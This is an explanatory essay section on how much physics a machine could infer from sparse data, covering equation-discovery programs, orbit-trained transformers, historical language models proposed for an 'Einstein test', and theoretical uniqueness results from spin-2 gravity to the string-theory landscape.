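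A commenter on *Einstein's Speed* asked what percentage of scientists who reasoned like Einstein turned out to be right. Nobody in the discussion had a figure. Yudkowsky warns that history mostly preserves the names of those who reached the answer first, and tells readers to remember the many failures of armchair reasoning.

### Fitting numbers, extending a theory and inventing one

Gauss needed only a hundred bits because others had already established the law, and he just had to find six numbers to fit it. A superintelligence might need even less data for such a task, but the available sightings may not be enough to determine the numbers, however good the calculation, as with Le Verrier's comet.

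Le Verrier had to extend a theory by deciding what to add to the known solar system. To start, he needed an orbit measured precisely enough to reveal an anomaly, and he then needed a further observation to check his explanation. The apple video shows no such anomaly, because the fall departs from constant acceleration by far less than the camera can measure.

Einstein had to invent a new framework with few observations that Newton's theory could not explain. But he had two successful theories that contradicted each other, which physicists had established through a great many experiments. He used the contradiction to work out which parts of Newton's theory to give up. A reasoner that has seen only an apple fall has no such contradiction to work from.

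## What machines have inferred from limited data

Researchers can decide exactly what a machine starts with and how much data it receives, which they cannot do with a historical scientist such as Einstein. Some have given programs measurements of moving bodies and checked whether the output contained the law of motion. Others have trained language models only on texts written before a discovery, then asked the models to make that discovery.

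### Programs that search for equations

In 2009, readers of *That Alien Message* argued about a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University. It used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The program built formulas from a fixed set of operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine, kept those that fit best, and recombined and altered them over many generations. Schmidt and Lipson recorded the motion of simple devices, including a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion is chaotic. After a day or two of computing, the program produced a correct formula for the double pendulum's energy.

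A search for quantities that stay constant can easily return trivial ones, such as sin²x + cos²x, which is constant whatever the data. Schmidt and Lipson avoided this by keeping only formulas that also predicted how one measured variable changes with another. They also chose which variables to give the search. With positions and speeds it found energy laws, and with accelerations added it found equations of motion. The critic who said that the makers had supplied 89 of the 90 bits was referring to this kind of choice.

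In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark of MIT tested a stronger program, AI Feynman, on 100 equations from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It found all 100, while Schmidt and Lipson's program found 71. For each equation, AI Feynman received a table of numbers generated from the equation and the units of each column. It then looked for features that formulas in physics often have, such as symmetry or parts that depend on separate variables. For Newton's law of gravitation, the table already had columns for the masses, the positions and the force. A webcam doesn't provide these quantities, and choosing them was a large part of Newton's work.

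In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues used data closer to raw observation. They trained a neural network on 30 years of motions of the Sun, planets and large moons, which also yielded the masses of the bodies. They then used symbolic regression to extract a formula from the network, and it was Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that the law of gravitation is the same at every place and in every direction. The recorded positions were also already cleaned up, because they came from a NASA service that calculates them by fitting a theory of gravity to observations.

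### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A general-purpose network starts with far fewer hints. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters (the numbers a network learns during training). They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's law, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained the transformer to predict the next position. The training data came to 20 billion tokens, the small units into which it divides its input. In solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

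Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model used anything like gravity by training it further to output the force on each planet. They then used symbolic regression to fit a formula to its outputs for each of five samples of solar systems. This produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's law, and three did not contain the distance between the planet and its sun. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law for every sample.

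The model did not lack data, but like Solomonoff's predictor, it could predict well without the true law. Vafa and colleagues had left the planets' pull on one another out of the simulation, so every simulated planet followed a fixed ellipse, and a model could predict its path just as accurately by continuing that ellipse. Real planets depart from their ellipses, which is why Le Verrier needed Newton's law to find Neptune.

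The force test was also partly unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path, for the same reason that a video cannot show how heavy a falling apple is. This may explain why the model got the planet's mass wrong, but not why the distance was missing, since the model received the positions directly.

Two groups returned to the experiment in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued that the extra training had erased what the model had learned. The data for that training contained stars of only one mass, and the network's internal signals tracked speed and distance less well afterward. Without changing the trained network, they fitted a linear readout, a weighted sum of its internal signals, to the true forces. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the readout's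 correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the retrained model. A formula fitted to the readout contained the inverse square of the distance, plus a leftover term.

The same kind of readout applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had partly calculated the force. But the researchers had to supply the true forces to find the right weighted sum. Vafa and colleagues had already objected to this method in general, because many different quantities may be readable from a network's signals, and the readout can't show which of them the network uses. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The network contained information about the force, but only someone who already knew about forces would have found it.

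According to *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the original transformer had trouble learning even how positions relate in space, because Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and the network initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not grow. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how accurately a linear readout recovered the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse, where 1 is perfect.

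| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had, when it was given a hundred positions. When it was given only two, which were too few to fit an ellipse, it calculated the force instead. This works because, under Newton's law, two positions a short time apart determine the third. The webcam claim needs three frames for the same reason. The network with a hundred positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so a training process that rewarded only accuracy would have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force.

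Liu and colleagues call their additions minimal, and these additions are much weaker than the laws of motion that Lemos and colleagues had built in. Choosing one context length from a thousand takes about ten bits of information. But the researchers chose a length of two because they knew the form of Newton's law, and they simplified the problem by using a single strength of gravity. Their network also doesn't output an equation, and they note that someone still has to know what to look for in its signals.

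These experiments support titotal more than Yudkowsky on one point, that a general learning method does not automatically find the law behind its data. They are not evidence against a reasoner that deliberately searches for short laws, as Yudkowsky's superintelligence would, because neither transformer did that.

### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a harder trial, in which a language model is trained on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards this as a test of general intelligence. Some computer scientists call any such retrospective trial an Einstein test. The same design would work for special relativity with a cutoff before 1905.

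A complete library from 1911 would contain much of general relativity. Einstein had already published special relativity, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and a first prediction that the Sun bends starlight. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the calculus of curved spaces in 1900, though Einstein did not take it up until Grossmann directed him to it in 1912. Astronomers knew about the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. The test therefore measures whether a machine can complete the theory given nearly everything Einstein had. A pass would be remarkable, but it would be little evidence of what a machine could infer from three frames of an apple.

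In the first well-known attempt, a project called Machina Mirabilis, independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla wanted the model to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration.

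The model's best answer on the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy. But most answers failed. According to Zhang, the model produced plausible-sounding physics but was usually imitating the phrases of old books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

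Even the best answer is weak evidence of discovery. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss that theory at length, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Einstein's advance was to tie the energy of each packet to the light's frequency, which gives a formula that experimenters can check. Hla also did much of the model's work by choosing which observations to put in the prompts. Physicists in 1900 had hundreds of unexplained observations, and someone who knows the later history can pick out the few that mattered. The prompt about the lift gave the model even more help, because noticing that example was one of Einstein's main steps.

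Hla's model also had to find special relativity before it could attempt the general theory. A second version narrows the gap slightly. Its model card, mhla's *GPT-1905*, lists a training set of about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. That cutoff is late enough to include Planck's first work on heat radiation and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but too early for anything by Einstein on relativity.

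### Leaks from the future

A historical model is useful for such a test only if its training data contains nothing from after its cutoff date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe how hard this is in *Introducing talkie*. They trained their model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They filtered the text for anachronisms, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws.

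Some leaks come from misdated documents, and others from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Transcription errors in scanned text also slow learning. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions made only 30% of the progress it would have made with human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI transcribers make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

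Training a raw text predictor to answer questions can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues began this training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one modern language model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this affects talkie's behaviour. After this process, an earlier version answered in lists, in the style of a modern website.

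In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care over this stage. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. They limited the practice answers to words from a single historical passage and a short list of function words such as "the". They still used modern models to help write and select some of the questions.

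To check for leaks of later text, Luo and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities changed little over time. This is good evidence that most of the later text is absent from the training data, but it can't rule out small leaks. One stray page about Einstein would hardly change an average over thousands of events, yet it might be enough to compromise a test on general relativity.

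None of these models meets the exact conditions of Hassabis's test. Talkie's cutoff is nineteen years too late, and popular books on relativity were common by 1930. TypewriterLM's is closer, but Einstein and Grossmann had published their draft theory by 1913. Training on English-language books keeps out the answer, since they would have contained little about the draft, but it also keeps out most of what a physicist in 1911 would have read. Einstein wrote in German, and Ricci-Curbastro and Levi-Civita published their calculus in French. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, although the books that form most of the rest include some science.

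### Why small historical models can't show the limit

A model's failure to find general relativity is informative only if the model could have solved an easier problem. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. GPT-1900 is Hla's model with the 1900 cutoff, and Qwen3-4B is a small modern model for comparison.

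| Model | Latest training text | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions correct | Harder questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so it is not a fair test of whether machines can discover relativity. Some of the questions also assume knowledge that nobody had in 1900, which exaggerates the gap between GPT-1900 and modern models. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and a modern counterpart of the same size shrank by about half.

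Qwen3-4B has fewer parameters than TypewriterLM but was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 600 times as much text, so size alone doesn't explain these scores. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022. There would be even less surviving text from before 1911. With present training methods, there may not be enough old writing to produce a historical model nearly as strong as today's best systems.

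The way researchers question a model also affects the result. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Among the models that could be scored by the probability they gave to authentic answers, the raw version of talkie came first, ahead of a modern model with 72 billion parameters. It chose the correct answer to 44% of knowledge and inference questions, compared with 25% for the version tuned for conversation. When models had to write their own answers, the historical ones could not compete with commercial models. A historical model may therefore have learned more than it shows in conversation.

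### Whether language models can find new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) makes a different argument, that larger models of the same kind would fail too. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction invents a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result. Le Verrier used abduction when he proposed an unseen planet beyond Uranus.

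Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, since Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. Einstein could not have deduced the theory's axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have made what Einstein called a jump, and attributes it to imagining physical situations such as the falling lift. In Zahavy's view, a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but its structure prevents it from making the jump to them. Zahavy proposes adding world models, which simulate physical scenes consistently.

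The argument about data is right about new measurements. But Einstein also had to reconcile special relativity with Newton's theory, and looking for one short theory that keeps what was right in both is still a kind of compression, though of theories instead of observations. Even if discovery needs abduction, that doesn't mean language models can't do it. A system can propose many sets of axioms, deduce the consequences of each, and discard those that fail. Finding out whether it would ever propose the right set takes experiments, and the historical models are too weak to settle the question.

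Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They find AI examples of the first two, such as protein-structure prediction and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but put only a question mark in the column for AI discoveries of new frameworks. They don't think a lack of creativity explains the gap, and cite an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in geometry and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra from Anthropic's model Fable.

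Shalyt and colleagues argue that a system can easily produce new ideas if it can search a large enough space, but that it is much harder to judge which strange idea is worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make this judgment, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards what most experts would accept, whereas a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts until it succeeds.

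This fits the distinction between writing down general relativity and keeping it under serious consideration. A machine that can generate billions of theories gains little from including Einstein's unless it can tell that his deserves attention. But Einstein abandoned his draft theory partly because it gave the wrong figure for Mercury, so Shalyt and colleagues overstate their historical case when they write that he did not use data about Mercury to build general relativity. A machine might likewise compensate for poor judgment by testing more candidates against the few measurements available.

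### What current models can deduce

Language models now look better at deduction than Zahavy conceded. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a leading expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human help, got 49 right at an average cost of under three dollars each. Without internet access it still got 46 right, which suggests that it had absorbed much of the physics literature during training.

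One problem concerned a black string, an extended relative of a black hole. A published paper had covered the case of five spacetime dimensions, and the task was to calculate a related quantity in four. This required finding the right method, adapting the equations, and solving them numerically near points where they break down. It took one of the paper's authors about a day. Given Einstein's equations, a system with this ability could easily work out the motion of Mercury's perihelion, and would be unlikely to get the Sun's mass wrong by a factor of ten, as Einstein and Besso did.

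Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. They note that physicists reach such a calculation only after constructing a theory and choosing what to ask of it. By October 2026, AI agents had solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, but had made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of research problems, includes 43 in which the solver must work out what follows when the conditions of a published theory change. The remaining failures in its tests involve missing arguments and the structure of theories as well as algebra.

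The lack of a breakthrough is not strong evidence that AI systems can't construct theories. Human physicists have not had a new fundamental theory confirmed by experiment since they completed the Standard Model in the 1970s. Shalyt and colleagues recognise that the remaining theories may be too complicated or hard to test. A historical test avoids this problem because a successful theory is known to exist. Shalyt and colleagues suggest artificial worlds with hidden laws for the same reason.

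### What a clean test would need

A model fit for Hassabis's test would need the deductive skill of GPT-6 Astra without its knowledge of physics after 1911. Old text alone may not provide that skill. Mathematics might supply some of it, since computers can generate and check unlimited exercises, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't limit the mathematics a superintelligence can use. But modern mathematics contains hints about general relativity. Geometers study "Einstein manifolds", and a theorem from the 1970s shows that, under a few assumptions, Einstein's field equation is the only one possible. The testers would have to remove such material or leave out most geometry developed after 1911.

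The physics library would need to include German, French and Italian journals, with their tables of measurements intact. Before asking about gravity, the testers should check that the model can solve examination problems from 1910 and rediscover easier results that they have held back. If it can't do either, its failure on relativity would mean very little. Training models of several sizes would show whether performance improves with scale. Talkie is a small precedent, since its training text predates digital computers but it can sometimes write one-line computer programs from a few examples. Levine and colleagues found that such models improve slowly at this as they grow.

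The prompts must not give the answer away. A fair prompt might ask for a theory of gravity consistent with everything in the library, or list Mercury's orbit among many other anomalies, most of which turned out not to matter. The testers would have to fix the prompts in advance and report every attempt, because one good answer in ten thousand could be luck. To pass, the model should derive the extra 43 arcseconds a century in the precession of Mercury's orbit. It should also predict that starlight passing the Sun's edge bends by 1.75 arcseconds, without having seen that figure. Nordström's theory would be a useful control, since a model that combined relativity with gravity in the simplest way might well arrive at that theory and go no further.

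Testers could use Underwood and colleagues' method of scoring probabilities without waiting for the model to produce the field equations. They could present Einstein's final equations alongside his draft, Nordström's theory and several invented rivals, and compare the probabilities the model gives them. They would have to write all the theories in the same notation and at similar length, so that style did not decide the result. The score would show, in bits, how far general relativity was from the top of the model's list. This would be closer to testing Yudkowsky's claim than requiring the model to conclude that the theory is true.

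## Whether a theory of everything would leave only one possible physics

Ranking Einstein's equations against invented rivals makes sense only if the rivals could have been true. In 2008, Nick doubted that an AI could deduce chemistry from a falling rock, unless only one theory of everything is consistent. Another reader recalled Einstein's question of whether God had any choice in creating the universe, and took it to mean that someone might derive the state of the entire universe from no sensory data.

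Einstein meant something weaker. His assistant Ernst Straus remembered him asking whether the demand for logical simplicity leaves any freedom at all. In his autobiographical notes of 1949, Einstein wrote that he expected the final laws to contain no arbitrary constants, and admitted that this was only a faith in the simplicity of nature. Even laws without arbitrary constants would not fix the state of the universe, just as the law of gravitation allows a solar system with eight planets or with three.

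Taken literally, Nick's condition is false. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton invented by the mathematician John Conway, is consistent, and its rule is a complete theory of everything that happens on its grid. Logic alone therefore allows many possible physics, though whether such worlds exist, as they would if every mathematical structure did, is a separate question. Physicists have proved several uniqueness results, but each starts from premises that go beyond logic, and a reasoner with a webcam can use them only if it can obtain those premises.

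### Gravity from a massless particle

In quantum theory, particles carry forces, and each kind of particle has a fixed spin, a built-in amount of rotation. The undergraduate commenting on *That Alien Message* noted that gravity attracts, which suggests a carrier of even spin. A spin-1 carrier, like the photon, makes like charges repel. A spin-0 carrier leads to theories of gravity such as Nordström's. In the 1960s the physicist Steven Weinberg showed that much follows from spin 2.

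Weinberg considered a collision that also gives off one massless particle of very low energy. Each particle n in the collision contributes to this emission according to how strongly it couples to the carrier. All observers in steady motion agree on the result only if a certain total is the same before and after the collision:

spin 1: the sum of eₙ

spin 2: the sum of fₙ × pₙ

spin 3: the sum of gₙ × pₙ × pₙ

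Here pₙ is the energy and momentum of particle n, and eₙ, fₙ and gₙ are its couplings. The first line is the conservation of electric charge. The second requires collisions to conserve the sum of the particles' energies and momenta weighted by fₙ. Collisions generally conserve only the unweighted total, so every fₙ must have the same value. Gravity must therefore act on everything alike, which Eötvös had needed delicate measurements to confirm. Ordinary collisions can't satisfy the third line unless every gₙ is zero, so a massless particle of spin 3 or more cannot carry a long-range force.

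If gravity acts on all energy, it also acts on its own energy. The simplest spin-2 equation is consistent only when the energy of its source is conserved, but matter exchanges energy with the gravitational field. Physicists therefore add the field's energy to the source. This changes the field's energy, which requires another correction, and so on without end. In *Self-Interaction and Gauge Invariance*, Stanley Deser rewrote the equations so that one added term replaces the whole series of corrections, and arrived at Einstein's theory.

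| Premise | Where physicists got it |
|---|---|
| Quantum theory | Heat radiation, spectra and the stability of atoms |
| Lorentz invariance | Experiments on light and electricity |
| The carrier has no mass | Gravity's reach across the solar system and beyond |
| The carrier has spin 2 | Attraction rules out spin 1, and the bending of starlight rules out spin 0 |
| Influences pass only between neighbouring points | The success of theories that assume it |

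The video of the apple provides none of these, but a reasoner who got the first two from elsewhere would need very little more. This supports a reader's comment to titotal that someone who already knew quantum field theory would find general relativity a more natural hypothesis than Newton's law.

The derivation has gaps. *From Gravitons to Gravity* calls the step-by-step version "the conventional wisdom" and points out that it depends on how one defines the energy and momentum of the spin-2 field, which physicists can do in more than one way. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) accepts that the argument singles out Einstein's dynamics, but not that it explains why the same field also determines distances, durations and which events can influence which. The argument starts from a flat spacetime and adds a field to it.

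*Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014) reviews the proof and limits it to low energies. Other terms can appear in the equations at high energies, but at a distance of one metre physicists expect quantum corrections to Newton's law of only about one part in 10⁷⁰. When readers discussed Pearson's proposed test in 2008, one asked what would happen if general relativity were wrong and the AI left it out because it had spotted the flaw. Another answered that the AI's better theory should still agree with general relativity wherever people had tested it. The spin-2 argument supports this answer, because any deeper theory with such a particle has to look like Einstein's at low energies.

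### Lovelock's theorem

In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved a uniqueness theorem that does not rely on quantum theory. It concerns the metric, the ten numbers at each point of spacetime that fix distances and times. *Modified Gravity and Cosmology* (2011) gives the result for theories that follow from an action, a single quantity from which physicists derive a theory's equations. In four-dimensional spacetime, if the action depends only on the metric and the equations contain no derivatives higher than the second, the equations must be Einstein's, with or without a cosmological constant.

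The premises have mixed origins:

- **Four dimensions.** People observe three of space and one of time, though small extra ones could have escaped notice.
- **Only the metric.** The equal fall of all materials suggests that gravity is geometry. It doesn't rule out a further field that acts along with the metric.
- **Second derivatives at most.** This is partly a theoretical choice, since higher derivatives usually make a theory unstable.
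- **Conservation of energy and momentum.** Physicists learned this from experiment, and it limits the form of the equations.
- **Locality.** The equations at a point involve only what is at that point and right next to it.

Physicists who want a different theory of gravity drop one of these assumptions. *Post-Newtonian Gravity in Cosmology* (2017) lists the options, which are to add fields, allow higher derivatives or extra dimensions, let distant points influence each other directly, or change the form of the equations. Nordström's theory is an exception because its metric is restricted to that of flat spacetime multiplied by a single varying number.

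According to *Modified theories of Gravity* (2022), Einstein's action is one of several terms that Lovelock's conditions allow in more than four dimensions, and gravity may then travel faster or slower than light. String theory needs ten dimensions, which allow three extra terms, each with a coefficient that Lovelock's theorem doesn't fix.

Even in four dimensions, the theorem leaves two numbers to measure, the strength of gravity and the cosmological constant. Einstein introduced the cosmological constant in 1917 and later gave it up. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. A small positive cosmological constant explains this, but nobody had been able to derive its value.

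### Quantum theory from five axioms

The spin-2 argument assumes quantum theory, so a reasoner without laboratory data would also need a source for quantum theory. In 2001 the physicist Lucien Hardy rebuilt its basic mathematics from five axioms, none of which includes a measured quantity. He assigned two numbers to each system. N is the largest number of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty, and K is the number of probabilities needed to describe a state completely. Both are 2 for a classical coin, while the simplest quantum system has an N of 2 and a K of 4.

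Hardy's axioms are, roughly:

1. Relative frequencies settle down to definite probabilities in repeated trials.
2. K depends only on N, and takes the smallest value the other axioms allow.
3. A system confined to some of its states behaves like a smaller system.
4. When two systems combine, their values of N multiply, and so do their values of K.
5. A continuous, reversible change can lead from any pure state (one that is not a mixture of others) to any other.

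It follows that K is a power of N. Classical probability has K = N and fails the fifth axiom because a coin can't pass smoothly from heads to tails through other pure states. The next power, K = N², gives quantum theory. The fourth axiom excludes a version of quantum theory that uses only real numbers. That version has K = 3 when N = 2, so the axiom requires K = 9 for two such systems together, but they have K = 10.

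This is the best evidence that pure thought could have led to quantum mechanics. A superintelligence exploring theories of probability would surely come across K = N², but it would also come across K = N, and the only difference is whether pure states change continuously. Seeing the apple fall smoothly would not show which is right, because a classical object can also move smoothly through infinitely many distinguishable positions. Hardy's argument is about systems with a few distinguishable states, and physicists learned how those behave from atoms and light. Hardy also knew which theory the axioms had to produce.

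The second axiom is a preference for simplicity, and without it the argument doesn't exclude K = N³ or higher powers. The result is also only a framework. It doesn't include electrons or forces, or set the number of dimensions.

### String amplitudes from a few assumptions

String theory is the most developed attempt to combine gravity with quantum theory. It replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, and each way of vibrating appears as a different particle. Recent work has tried to derive its formulas without assuming strings. This approach, the bootstrap, starts from general conditions on a scattering amplitude, the quantity that gives the probability of each outcome when particles collide. For one type of string it is the Veneziano amplitude:

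A(s, t) = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s − t)

Here s is the square of the collision energy, t measures how much momentum the particles exchange, and Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole.

Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024), in *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings*, assumed Lorentz invariance, locality and properly behaved probabilities, and worked only to the leading approximation. They added two special assumptions, that the amplitude falls faster than any power of the energy and that, at certain values of t, the contributions of all particles above some level cancel. Exactly one amplitude, the Veneziano amplitude, satisfies these conditions, and the solution also gives the masses of all the particles. One would hardly expect any solution, because the number of unknowns up to level n grows as 3n while the number of equations grows as n².

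The uniqueness depends on the exact assumptions, though. If the amplitude only has to vanish at high energy, the equations have a three-parameter family of solutions. When Cheung and colleagues let the cancellation start a few levels late, they found up to 27 independent ways to vary the Veneziano amplitude slightly, though some or all of these may fail later checks.

A year later, in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) replaced the cancellation with a different condition and also obtained the string amplitude for gravity, the Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude. They had shown that certain parts of any such amplitude must be zero at particular points, and they assumed that there are no other zeros. They call this "our least conservative condition" and grant that extra zeros would not be inconsistent. The assumption, like Hardy's second axiom, is a preference for the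 simplest case.

Others have replaced these conditions with supersymmetry, which pairs particles of different spins. The maximal version has as many pairings as possible. In *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026) studied collisions of up to six particles and found links between coefficients that physicists could normally choose freely. When the strength of the basic force is set to 1, one coefficient must be two fifths of the square of another. The string values, π⁴/90 and π²/6, satisfy this exactly. Numerical limits then narrowed the allowed values toward those of the Veneziano amplitude.

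That derivation also needs a mirror-symmetry condition on six-particle collisions, so supersymmetry does not lead to strings by itself. Elvang and colleagues name a known theory that has the supersymmetry but breaks this condition, a version of maximally supersymmetric Yang–Mills theory with some massive particles.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*, turned the numerical evidence into a proof for forces like electromagnetism. For gravity, their equations also allow a rival amplitude with infinitely many spins at a single mass. They need a further assumption to exclude it. *A Dispersive Bootstrap for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude* (2026) likewise needs two extra assumptions to recover the exact string values for gravity in ten dimensions with maximal supersymmetry.

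Numerical closeness can also mislead. In *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*, Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026) calculated a limit on how small one coefficient can be. As they refined the calculation, the limit came within about one part in ten thousand of the string value, but they then constructed two amplitudes that satisfy the same conditions and have a coefficient below that value. Strings are the minimum only if the amplitude also falls exponentially at high energy, a condition they took from a known relation between string amplitudes. In *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude*, Wan and Zhou (2026) also explicitly list "some additional stringy input" among their premises.

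None of the special premises comes from observation. Colliders have found no supersymmetric partner of any known particle. The rapid fall at high energy is known to fail for the strong force, which the Veneziano amplitude first described. Gabriele Veneziano proposed the amplitude in 1968, but experiments found far more violent deflections than it predicts, because protons and similar particles contain quarks. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that theories of this type cannot become arbitrarily soft. A reasoner in 1968 who treated softness as a requirement of consistency would have settled on the wrong theory.

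Even if only one amplitude is possible, more than one theory might produce it. *A four-dimensional conformal construction of Virasoro–Shapiro amplitudes* (2026) obtains the same four-particle formula in four dimensions without assuming strings.

### The numbers that theory leaves open

The Standard Model has 19 free parameters: three force strengths, nine masses of quarks and charged leptons, four numbers that describe how quarks mix, two for the Higgs field, and one for a possible asymmetry in the strong force. The masses and mixing of neutrinos add at least seven more. No accepted theory fixes any of these values, and as far as anyone knows, the Standard Model would be just as consistent if the electron were 10% heavier.

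String theory once seemed likely to leave only one possible physics, because its basic equations contain no adjustable pure numbers. But it needs six extra dimensions of space, which must be curled up too small to see. These dimensions can take many shapes, and fields similar to magnetic fields can thread the holes in each shape in whole-number amounts called fluxes. Every stable arrangement, or vacuum, has its own particles and forces. The usual estimate of 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua corresponds to about ten possible values for each of 500 fluxes. In 2015 Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang estimated that a single shape in a related version of the theory allows about 10²⁷²,⁰⁰⁰ vacua.

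These estimates count candidates rather than worked-out universes. Some string theorists suspect that few or none of the vacua with a positive cosmological constant would survive an exact calculation. Nobody has yet constructed a vacuum that reproduces both the Standard Model and the observed cosmological constant. The full collection, which physicists call the landscape, may therefore be much smaller than estimated, or it may be larger.

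Some well-understood theories also clearly describe a world other than ours. Physicists believe that the maximally supersymmetric theory Elvang and colleagues started from is consistent at any strength of its force, and in its simplest form it contains no atoms.

A string theorist may be right that the laws could not have been different and that the vacua are only different solutions of them, but Nick's exception would still fail. Chemistry depends on the mass and charge of the electron, which differ from one vacuum to another, so a reasoner who had proved that string theory was the only possible theory would still have to find out which vacuum it lived in.

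### Nick's doubt in numbers

At first sight, finding the vacuum does not take much data. Picking one of 10⁵⁰⁰ equally likely vacua requires

log₂(10⁵⁰⁰) = 500 × 3.32 ≈ 1,660 bits

A colour picture of 9 by 8 pixels holds 1,728 bits. Even Taylor and Wang's count corresponds to only about 900,000 bits, roughly an eighth of an uncompressed webcam frame. So having many consistent theories doesn't prevent a reasoner from finding the right one, and to that extent Nick was wrong.

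But a measurement can narrow down the candidates only if they predict different values for it. Measuring all 26 parameters to ten digits, far better than physicists can do for most of them, would supply about 860 bits. If the vacua were spread evenly over the possible values, about 10²⁴⁰ would match every measurement. The cosmological constant is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than a simple estimate suggests, so only about one in 10¹²⁰ of these would match it too, leaving about 10¹²⁰. Real vacua are surely not spread so evenly, but the calculation suggests how far the best measurements might be from singling one out.

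A video does much worse. A webcam records each colour in 256 steps. Averaging over the 920,000 pixels in three frames could improve on this by a factor of about 1,000 at best, so the video could supply perhaps 18 bits about any one constant, and only if the brightness of every pixel changed in proportion to it. Even if all 26 constants affected the picture that strongly, and the reasoner could separate their effects, the total would be under 500 bits. Most have no visible effect on an apple. To infer those that do, such as the electron's mass, the reasoner would first have to calculate how the apple's colour depends on them.

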